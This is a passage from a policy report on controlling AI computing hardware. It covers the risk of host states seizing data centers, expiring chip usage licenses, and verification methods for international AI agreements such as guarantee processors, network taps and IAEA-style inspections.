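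AI data centers may be the next targets. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that on November 30 the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened to hit US-linked AI data centers in the region if the White House ordered new strikes. The UAE was already changing its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, 2026) reports that the campus will probably become a network of sites around the country, and that officials are considering air defenses and underground buildings. Spreading the chips out limits the damage from one strike and would slow an invader. It would do much less to stop the UAE itself from seizing them, since it has police everywhere, and it would give inspectors more places to visit.

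Analysts raised the possibility of seizure before the war. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, written in 2025, suggests that Gulf states might "try to seize control of the chips" if they thought Washington was breaking its side of the deal, or if AI became important enough that they wanted more control. It also describes a reported plan for the UAE to receive 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with one fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Under that plan, seizing the American share would have given the UAE control of five times as many chips. It would have lost future shipments, but that loss becomes smaller relative to the number of chips already installed as that number grows.

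There is no evidence that the UAE intends to seize a data center. A seizure would end its partnership with companies whose money, models and engineers it wants, and it also relies on the United States for security. The danger is greater over the decade or more that a large campus may operate, since governments and alliances can change.

The United States has given up some of its influence. On July 14, 2026, the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the same export category as longstanding NATO allies. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), G42 can now buy advanced chips without the security conditions attached to its earlier shipments. BIS's November rule on Chinese customers applies in every country, so it restored part of the control over remote use, but it doesn't address a takeover by the host state. Just Security also reports that Emirati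 officials have reportedly promised to make G42 mostly American-owned. That would put more of its owners within reach of US courts, but its chips would still be in the UAE.

### What an operator can do with ordinary chips

Suppose an American cloud company runs a site with 100,000 ordinary AI chips and learns that soldiers are at the gate. It can still do a lot, mostly to protect its customers' data and models.

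The fastest step is to lock customers' and employees' accounts, so that nobody can use a stolen password to reach the company's other sites. If the company stores files only in encrypted form and keeps the keys abroad, it can also withhold the keys, leaving the host state with disks it can't read. Models in use are harder to protect, because a chip must hold the decrypted weights in its memory to run them. Shutting down the servers clears most of that memory, and confidential computing makes it harder to read while the servers are on.

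| Measure | Does it work after the captor cuts the network? | What the captor still has |
|---|---|---|
| Locking accounts | Only for systems outside the site | Chips that run once someone reinstalls the servers' software |
| Withholding keys kept abroad | Yes | Usable chips and unreadable files |
| Erasing models and keys at the site | Only if staff there do it, or the servers do it automatically | Usable chips |
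| Withdrawing staff | Yes, for those who can leave | Usable chips and perhaps the local employees |
| Stopping spare parts and updates | Yes | Chips that slowly break down |

An order to erase data or shut down servers has to arrive before the captor cuts the network cable, whereas withholding a key or a spare part requires no message. An operator could therefore set its servers to discard their keys after, say, an hour without contact. If the cause was only a broken cable, the operator could send the keys again once the connection returned. Permanently erasing data is riskier, so the operator would first need a copy in another country.

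The captor can also cut the data center's power, but it would mostly hurt itself by doing so. Just Security equates 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors with a 100-megawatt data center, so 100,000 would need almost 300 megawatts. A host state that controls the grid can easily supply that much, but an invader may have trouble doing so in a war zone and might prefer to take the chips home.

Withdrawing staff has limited effect because the company can fly its American engineers out only if the airport is open, and the host state can order local technicians to keep working. None of the measures stops the chips from running. After a seizure, the new holder can wipe the servers, install its own software and start training a model.

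### What the licenses would leave a captor

Now suppose the same 100,000 chips need usage licenses. Each license lasts 30 days of running time, and the issuer has staggered the renewals, so the chips have an average of 15 days left when the state seizes them. If the issuer stops renewing at once, the captor gets:

100,000 chips × 15 days = 1.5 million chip-days

With no such control and four years of useful life left, it would get:

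100,000 chips × 1,461 days ≈ 146 million chip-days

The licenses therefore deny the captor about 99% of the computing power. The remaining 1% would still be enough to repeat Meta's Llama 3 run more than one and a half times, since that run used 16,000 H100s for 54 days, or about 864,000 chip-days. If the supplier state fears a single dangerous training run, 15 days may be too long.

Using all of that allowance would take some planning, because some chips would run out of it every day. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a design in which the allowance falls with each operation the chip performs, so a chip that is switched on but idle keeps its allowance. The captor could hold some chips in reserve and swap them in as others ran out, but it would have to keep the power on throughout, since a restart clears the allowance. An operator with that kind of chip could therefore clear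 every allowance by shutting down the whole site before the soldiers reached the control room.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| What happens | Chip-days for the captor |
|---|---|
| Licenses with an average of 15 days left | 1.5 million |
| The operator shuts down the site first, and a restart clears every allowance | Almost none |
| The issuer renewed every license the day before | About 3 million |
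| The issuer keeps renewing for 30 days because it doesn't know about the takeover | 4.5 million |
| The captor breaks the lock on a tenth of the chips | 16 million |
| No licenses, but half the working chips fail each year for lack of parts | 49 million |
| No licenses, and all the chips last four years | 146 million |

A host state can choose when to act, so if all the licenses came due together, it would act the day after a renewal. Staggering the renewals removes that advantage, but renewal timing matters much less than the strength of the lock. If the state unlocks 10,000 chips, those chips alone yield 14.6 million chip-days over four years, enough to repeat the Llama 3 run about every three months. This would count as a failure by the off-switch design's own standard, even though 90% of the locks held. The calculation assumes that the state breaks the locks immediately; if it needed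 six months of laboratory work, the total would fall by about an eighth.

Running out of spare parts would restrain the host state less than the licenses would. Even if half the working chips failed each year, which is a harsh assumption, the state would still get more than 30 times as much computing as the licenses would allow. It could also strip broken servers to repair others. If it had unlocked only a tenth of the chips, the servers holding the other 90,000 would supply it with fans, power units and network cards for years.

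### Stolen harvesters and chipmaking machines

Companies have remotely disabled stolen equipment in wartime. In 2022 Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. GPS receivers in the machines showed that some went more than 700 miles to Chechnya. In *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, Fylyppov and Lister quote a local contact who said the thieves couldn't start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. The German broadcaster DW reports that the Swedish manufacturer Vaderstad, which made some of the stolen machines, also said they had been remotely locked.

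The lock kept the thieves from using the harvesters for at least a few weeks. But the contact also said they seemed to have found consultants in Russia to bypass it, and could sell the harvesters for parts if that failed. The case is a better precedent for theft than for the seizure of a data center, because a harvester in an open field can still receive a stop signal. A captor can easily cut the cable to a data center, so designs for AI chips rely on a permission that expires.

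The second precedent is closer to the chip industry but has not been used. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is their largest buyer. In 2024, anonymous sources said ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could remotely disable TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan, according to Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. ASML and TSMC declined to comment. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had already told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate.

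The same sources said that EUV machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts, so an invader who blocked the shut-off signal would gain little time. AI chips depend much less on their maker, since they can run for years without a visit from Nvidia and many of the parts around them come from other companies. Even if withdrawing support is enough to stop an EUV machine, stopping an AI chip would require a lock built into the chip.

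### The lawful buyer's objection

A license that expires looks like a threat to a host state that has kept its promises. Without a renewal, the chips stop working, whether soldiers have seized the data center or the two governments are only arguing about tariffs. A buyer would spend $4.5 billion on 100,000 chips at about $45,000 each, the price of the GB300s that Megaspeed imported, and a foreign official could make them useless within a month.

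Without a lock on the chips, a cutoff is slower and milder. The supplier state can block new chips, parts and American staff, but the installed chips keep running, and the host has perhaps years to find another supplier. Facility-bound controls are weak in a takeover because the chips keep running, but this also protects a lawful host in a cutoff.

China raised this concern publicly in July 2025. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, officials cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their location or let someone disable them remotely. The United States had reversed its restrictions on H20 sales only weeks earlier. Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed, and CSIS does not report that the regulator published evidence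 of one. But Congress was considering a bill to require location checks, so China had some reason to ask what later chips might contain.

MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that Nvidia repeated its denial in August. In the company's statement, Reber lists hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the equipment that uses Nvidia's processors, and objects to anyone disabling them without the user's knowledge or consent. A rule limited to data center chips would not affect most of that equipment. A license written into the sales contract would also be known to the buyer, unlike the hidden switch Reber describes. His objection about consent is harder to answer, because a buyer with no good alternative may sign the contract and still not feel that it agreed freely.

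Whether buyers would leave Nvidia over a lock depends on what alternatives they have. CSIS compares AI chips with the American F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or dropped plans to buy the F-35, partly because of US control over its software, though cost and a wish for independence also mattered. CSIS also cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which would have given the US government access to encryption keys. European and Asian companies responded by selling alternatives advertised as more private. Both cases make it plausible that Nvidia would lose sales if its chips had a lock, but neither shows how many.

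In 2025, a large buyer had few alternatives. Just Security cited projections that China's main advanced chip factory would make about 400,000 of Huawei's AI chips that year for all customers, fewer than the number of more powerful Nvidia chips reportedly promised to the UAE alone. Gulf investors have kept other options open. The Emirati fund MGX has invested in a Paris data center project with the French AI company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing company. A lock would give them another reason to look elsewhere, and if a buyer switched suppliers completely, the supplier state would lose all its influence over that buyer.

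### Shared keys, longer licenses and data embassies

One proposed remedy is to let several parties sign the licenses. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions countries that belong to an international agreement as possible authorizing parties, but leaves open how they would decide. The choice of signers largely determines who wins a dispute:

| Who must sign a renewal | If the host state seizes the site | If the supplier state cuts off a lawful host |
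|---|---|---|
| The supplier state alone | The chips stop | The chips stop |
| Both states | The chips stop | The chips stop |
| Either state | The chips keep running | The chips keep running |
| Any two of the supplier state, the host state and a third party | The third party decides | The third party decides |

Someone has to judge whether the host is a thief or a lawful buyer, and no arrangement with only the two states' keys can treat the two differently. A third signer can make that judgment, provided both states trust it and neither can pressure it. Such a signer is hard to find. A close American ally might not reassure Malaysia, and Washington might not accept a country that depends on Chinese trade. The signer would also want its own inspectors to find out what is happening at the site.

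Longer licenses would give a lawful host more time to negotiate or find other chips, but they would help a captor just as much. With one-year licenses and staggered renewals, 100,000 seized chips would have an average of about half a year left on their licenses, or 18 million chip-days in total, an eighth of what they could do without a lock. If a restart clears the allowance, a long license doesn't reliably protect the host, because after one power failure it would need new licenses from the issuer.

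A host could instead ask for a reserve of licenses. In Petrie's firmware design, the issuer can sign numbered licenses in advance, so a neutral bank or government could hold a year's supply and release them if the supplier state refused renewal without good cause. The security blocks use one-time numbers, so the issuer cannot sign their licenses in advance, and the neutral party would need its own signing key.

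A data embassy agreement lets a foreign government or company keep its data under its own country's law even though the computers are in the host state. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have both proposed versions, which CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* calls "digital embassies". Under such an agreement, an American company in Abu Dhabi could refuse an Emirati court's demand for its customers' files. This is useful in an ordinary legal dispute, and it makes a seizure a clearer breach of the host's promises, but it can't physically stop one. The law protecting embassies didn't prevent the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. A data embassy also does little to protect a lawful host if the supplier state cuts it off, since the agreement extends the reach of the supplier state's law inside the host's territory.

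To protect itself against an unjustified shutoff, the host would need a promise from the supplier. A treaty could require the supplier state to keep renewing licenses unless an agreed panel found a violation, to give 90 days' notice before stopping, and to pay for the chips' remaining useful life if it stopped without cause. For chips that cost $4.5 billion and had half their useful life left, that payment might be around $2 billion. This might deter a government from shutting off the chips in a trade dispute, though probably not in a war. The notice period would also need an exception for seizures, or a captor could use the chips for another 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. The supplier would then be tempted to call any serious dispute a seizure, so the panel would need to rule within days.

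## Verifying an international agreement on AI

An international agreement on AI would bind both sides, unlike an export deal, in which one government sets the rules and the other side is expected to obey them. Suppose the United States and China each promised not to train a model above an agreed size until it had passed safety tests. Each would run its own chips in its own buildings and would want proof that the other was keeping its promise.

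Evidence that satisfies an exporter might not satisfy a rival. The Chinese government has little reason to believe a signed reply from an Nvidia chip in Texas, because an American company controls the chip's keys and firmware. The US government would have the same doubts about a Huawei chip in Guizhou. If neither side can prove that it is complying, each may suspect the other of cheating and speed up its own work, which O'Gara and colleagues call a security dilemma.

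Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, divide the job into four questions:

- Did the declared computing happen as the state described it?
- Did that computing follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centers do anything else?
- Does the state have data centers it hasn't declared?

A state that wants to cheat will look for the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing a violation at a declared site but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, the state will hide a site, and the chance of catching it will be 30%.

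### Guarantees built into the chip

The most ambitious chip-borne proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which a series of three reports set out in 2025. In the design that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes, a protective enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor. To prove something about a training run, the system would work like this:

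1. Each guarantee processor records what its AI chip does.
2. The processors in a cluster exchange signed messages and combine their records.
3. They sign a summary, for example that the model took fewer than a certain number of operations.

The summary doesn't reveal the model, the code or even the exact number of operations. The enclosure erases the private key if someone breaks into it, so the chip can no longer sign anything. Petrie and Aarne add that the processor needs a reliable clock and a secure source of random numbers, and ideally signatures that a future quantum computer couldn't forge.

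States could limit the system to producing evidence. The chips would then run anything, but other states would expect an explanation from any state that couldn't account for its chips. Alternatively, the guarantee processor could block work that breaks an agreed set of rules. A quorum of states would sign each new version of the rules, and every processor would have to install an update at set intervals, such as every three months, or block its chip.

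As with a usage license that needs several signatures, the signers could deadlock, and if they missed the deadline, chips could stop working worldwide. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers extending the life of updates during a dispute and keeping a baseline set of rules as a fallback. The fallback would need careful drafting, because if it were looser than the current rules, any state that preferred it could get it by refusing to sign.

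### How rivals could trust the same processor

The guarantee processor is useful only if both sides trust it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could review an existing commercial design. This would be quick, but chip companies rush products to market and rarely plan for attacks by governments. Reviewers might also miss a deliberate weakness. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle flaws in two American encryption standards. Designing a new processor together would take longer, but each side's engineers could make the other side justify every design choice.

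If the two sides couldn't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own processor. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs didn't match. An American backdoor would fail unless the Chinese processor had the same one. The two sides would still have to trust the enclosure around both processors, so Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one side's enclosure inside the other's. They think the extra parts might raise the cost of the security measures from about 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. Using two processors also doubles the number of parts that can fail and lock an honest owner's chip.

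A sound design doesn't help if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors watch production and test about one finished device in 1,000, taking detailed images of its circuits. If someone slips *n* altered devices into the supply, the chance that inspectors pick at least one is:

1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>

The chance that sampling catches at least one altered device is 63% if 1,000 devices are altered, and almost 100% if 16,000 are, which is the number of chips Meta used for Llama 3. If ten are altered, the chance is only 1%, and even one altered device might be enough to steal a model. Sampling is therefore much better at enforcing limits on large training runs than at protecting secrets.

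The guarantee processor also can't detect the purpose of a computation. A search for security flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A state that makes its own chips can leave the agreement gradually by making new chips without guarantee processors.

Whether a state would want to leave depends on what it expects to gain. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives a simple model in which the agreement holds if three conditions are met: a state that breaks it has at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping today's balance of power. These numbers are close to a break-even point. If today's balance is worth 1, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, breaking the agreement is worth:

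0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

A government that thinks the risk of catastrophe is 2% would therefore see more reason to cheat, even with perfect hardware. The model shows what the agreement depends on, but nobody can measure these quantities well enough to predict what a real government would do.

### Checking the site without trusting the chips

Controls tied to a facility check everything around the chips, in case the chips' own reports are false. A state would declare its data centers, and inspectors would count the chips, seal the racks and install cameras and measuring devices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require monitoring of each site's power, heat and network traffic, and would let the verification body limit how fast chips exchange data. Training needs far more of this traffic than running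 a finished model, so a speed limit could obstruct training while still allowing finished models to run. Such a limit is becoming less reliable as developers learn to train with less communication. Ansari cites a training run, INTELLECT-1, whose machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

Power readings can show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity a site uses, but small errors matter at a large site. If inspectors can estimate the work only to within 5% at a site with 100,000 H100s, a dishonest operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips, enough to repeat the Llama 3 run in less than six months.

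Network records are more precise. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device to sit on the links between a data center's chips and the outside world. It computes a hash of the data that passes through. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint: changing one letter of the data produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The check would work in four steps:

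1. The device sends the hashes to the checking state, and the state that owns the data center stores the original data.
2. The checking state later picks some hashes at random.
3. The owner delivers the matching data to a secure verification facility, which recomputes the hashes to confirm that nobody has changed anything.
4. The facility repeats the declared computation and reports whether the results match and follow the rules.

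Neither side has to trust the other's processor. A glass splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the owner a copy of everything the checking state receives, so the owner can confirm that only the correct hashes are leaving. To keep the owner from smuggling information out through the timing of messages or spare fields in their headers, the device evens out the timing and fills the fields with random numbers that both sides helped generate.

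If the owner has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however much traffic the site handles. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. A working treaty would cost far more, because owners would have to store huge amounts of data and someone would have to build the verification facility.

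The device is meant to catch forbidden results as they leave the site, but it can't stop the forbidden computation. Someone could also carry a disk out of the building or install a hidden radio link, so the site still needs guards and physical inspections.

If inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner can switch the chips off, and inspectors can check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a dependable last resort because one switch can cut the power to a whole site. However, it works only while the host state cooperates. If the state refuses, its refusal can count as a violation of the agreement, as it can in nuclear inspections, but somebody still has to decide how to respond.

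### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues recommend using several kinds of evidence so that a cheater has to defeat all of them. They describe six layers, each of which could eventually help answer all four of their questions:

| Layer | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code, data and models the chips used | Commercial versions exist, but they need much stronger protection |
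| Network taps | Whether the data moving between chips fits the declared work | Needs new devices and better methods of analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs sensors, tests and a trusted place to repeat the work |
| Whistleblower programs | Whether staff know of hidden sites or false reports | Could start with little preparation |
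| Interviews with staff | Whether people's accounts agree | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, secret projects and false reports | Already in use, though agencies may not be able to share their evidence |

The verification layers that could start soonest depend on people. A secret project with 2,000 employees has many potential whistleblowers, but one with 50 carefully chosen officers may have none. The technical layers depend less on people's willingness to come forward, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

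Adding layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If each of three independent layers has a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they have an 88% chance. Layers aren't fully independent if the same security service can threaten the employees, tamper with the meters and control who enters the building.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford University, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic about devices outside the chip than about new features inside it. Inspectors can't check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and a new chip would take several years to design and spread. A measuring device can be much simpler, and the two sides could build it together in an older chip factory, perhaps after only several months of focused work.

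That estimate covers the devices, and a complete system would take longer. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data center computing but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their system also requires the parties to build and guard a neutral data center together, to run tests on secret data. They expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years.

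### Why old chips still need inspectors

In April 2026 Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari's treaty scheme has six core mechanisms. Physical inspection is ready now, and governments already restrict and monitor some chip-making equipment. The other four still need research and development: tamper-resistant counters in the chip, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, flexHEGs, and hardware off-switches.

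Their timetable is the same as for hardened license checks, with 18 months to four years of development and four more years to spread. If work begins at the start of 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. New features can be required because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and Ansari expects that concentration to weaken between about 2032 and 2036. The slower schedule would therefore finish more than two years after the start of that window.

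The spread of a new mechanism depends on how fast the world adds computing power. Suppose every new AI chip has the mechanism from a certain date and nobody retires the old ones. If the total stock of computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, the old chips' share after *t* years is:

old share = 1 ÷ g<sup>t</sup>

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had been growing about 3.3 times a year, or doubling every seven months. Growth could slow because of limits on money and electricity, or because the agreement itself capped chip production, as some proposals would. The table therefore includes two slower rates:

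| Years after the change | Stock grows 3.3 times a year | Stock doubles each year | Stock grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 83% |
| 2 | 9% | 25% | 69% |
| 3 | 3% | 13% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 6% | 48% |

A strict agreement could slow the spread of its own hardware controls. If a production cap held growth to 20% a year, nearly half the world's computing power would still come from old chips after four years.

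Even at the fastest rate, a small share of computing power without the new mechanism can be a large amount. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If every chip made from tomorrow had the mechanism, those 20.2 million would still work without it, and training Llama 3 took less than a thousandth of that number. If the stock of computing power without the mechanism grew 3.3-fold a year, it would be about six times as large after 18 months of development.

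Old chips therefore need facility checks as long as enough of them still function for someone to break the agreement with them. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' sales records, followed by registration and random inspections. The census should be able to find most of the chips, because a fairly small number of large companies own them. Owners could send some chips back to have guarantee processors fitted. Network taps and power meters are especially useful here because they work with chips of any age.

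### Hidden sites and homemade chips

Inspections can't cover a site that nobody has declared, and chip-borne controls can't cover a chip made without them. Each can fill in for the other, except when someone puts an uncontrolled chip in a hidden building:

| | Declared site | Undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| Chip with a built-in control | Both kinds of control work | The chip's rules still apply, and its missing reports may raise an alarm |
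| Chip without one | Inspectors, taps and meters work | Neither works, so someone has to find the site |

Large sites are easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, mainly from their cooling equipment. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, which could repeat the Llama 3 training run in 86 days. Satellites may miss smaller sites, and a state could build 20 sites of 5 megawatts each, with 100,000 H100s in total, and connect them. Training across so many sites would be slower, but Harack and colleagues think a robust agreement should assume that it will work well.

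Ownership records are better than satellite images but still incomplete. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI had located only 15% of all the chips in particular facilities, though it was looking for large sites rather than every chip. The gap is large enough to include a hidden data center, though it isn't evidence that one exists.

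China's own chips are the hardest case for built-in controls. The United States can tell Nvidia what to put in its chips, but it can't tell Huawei. If some new chips never get the mechanism, coverage stops improving at some point. Suppose a state makes 5% of the world's new computing power without built-in controls. With the total growing 3.3 times a year, the uncovered share after three years is:

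3% + (5% × 97%) ≈ 8%

The old chips' part of that figure soon becomes tiny, but the 5% remains for as long as the agreement lasts. One country could hold all of it, which is the situation its rival fears.

China would have to build the controls into its own chips, presumably in return for the United States doing the same, and inspectors would need access to chip factories on both sides. There are few such factories. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex. A known factory could still make more chips than it reports, so inspectors would have to compare its output with its supplies. Ansari notes that experts disagree about how far behind Chinese chip making is. The more it catches up, the less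 an agreement can rely on controls that only American companies install.

Intelligence agencies would have to do much of the searching for hidden sites. Aarne and Petrie suggest that agencies could watch for unexplained buildings, companies that look like fronts, and AI researchers who suddenly change their habits. Such intelligence is hard to share in an agreement, because a government that accuses its rival may have to choose between proving the charge and protecting its source.

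### What nuclear inspections can teach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's verification tools. The agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and with other information, such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. A state can falsify its own report fairly easily, but making all the other evidence agree with it is much harder.

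Nuclear plants also give the IAEA itemized lists of their material, which inspectors compare with earlier lists and records of shipments. The same bookkeeping would work for a data center:

expected chips = last count + deliveries − chips sent away − chips destroyed

Suppose a site had 100,000 chips at the last count, then received 20,000, sent 5,000 away and destroyed 3,000. It should now have 112,000. If inspectors find 111,200, the owner has to explain 800 missing chips. Accounting for chips is in one way easier than accounting for nuclear material, because chips come in whole units with serial numbers, while a nuclear plant may have to measure powders and liquids. But Krawec rates the feasibility of such reports as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them. She thinks independent researchers could start sooner with a public database of news, company announcements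 and shipping records.

The comparison with nuclear material fails when inspectors want to know how a state is using its chips. Nuclear material emits radiation that detectors can pick up at a border, and nuclear work can leave traces that inspectors can sample. A chip gives off heat while it runs, like other electronics, and afterward looks the same whether it trained a prohibited model or answered routine questions. An operator can switch it between these jobs in seconds.

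Periodic visits are therefore a much weaker check on AI. At 16-bit precision, 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips have about as much computing power as 250,000 H100s, so they could repeat the Llama 3 training run in three and a half days. An inspector who came once a month would probably see only permitted work. The IAEA increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance alongside its inspections, and an AI agreement would need continuous records from the start.

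A trained model is also harder to contain than nuclear material, because anyone who steals its weights can copy them endlessly. If inspectors discover a violation a week late, confiscating the chips won't recover the model. This is a strong argument for rules that the chip enforces before a training run begins, provided both sides trust the chip.

The IAEA is also a useful guide to how much power states will give inspectors. It works with the consent of its members and can't switch off a reactor. When it finds an apparent violation, it mainly reports it to the UN Security Council. States that insisted on those limits for nuclear plants may not let a foreign body stop their data centers.

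### Secrets and spying

The strongest political objection is that inspectors could be spies. An AI developer's data center holds its models, training methods and customers' data, and a rival would learn a lot from seeing any of them. The usual reply is to let inspectors see only the answer to a narrow question. In the neutral data center that Harack and colleagues describe, one state supplies its model and another supplies a secret test. Both states can examine the software in advance, and only the result leaves the data center.

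The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of confidential testing with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. That is encouraging, but everyone involved wanted the pilot to work. A neutral data center would hold secrets that hostile governments badly wanted, and Baker and colleagues warn that today's confidential computing is probably hackable. The strict limit on what can leave the building is more reassuring, because a single pass or fail result carries almost no information. A checking state could still learn something by running thousands of well-chosen tests, so the agreement would also have to limit the number of tests.

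Some governments may not want to say where their data centers are, since the list would help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in 2026 make the concern more concrete, but those sites were hardly secret, and large data centers are visible from space. This concern is stronger for small military sites. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centers in shipping containers, which inspectors could check and seal before the owner moved them to a secret location.

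Governments could also misuse the system against their own people. A record of what every chip does could help a government watch dissidents or favor large companies over small competitors. Baker and colleagues would therefore cover only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out most universities and businesses. That limit protects privacy, but it also leaves out smaller and shorter projects, which will become more capable as chips and training methods improve. Lowering the limit would cover more of those projects, but also many more people who have nothing to do with the rivalry the agreement was meant to manage.
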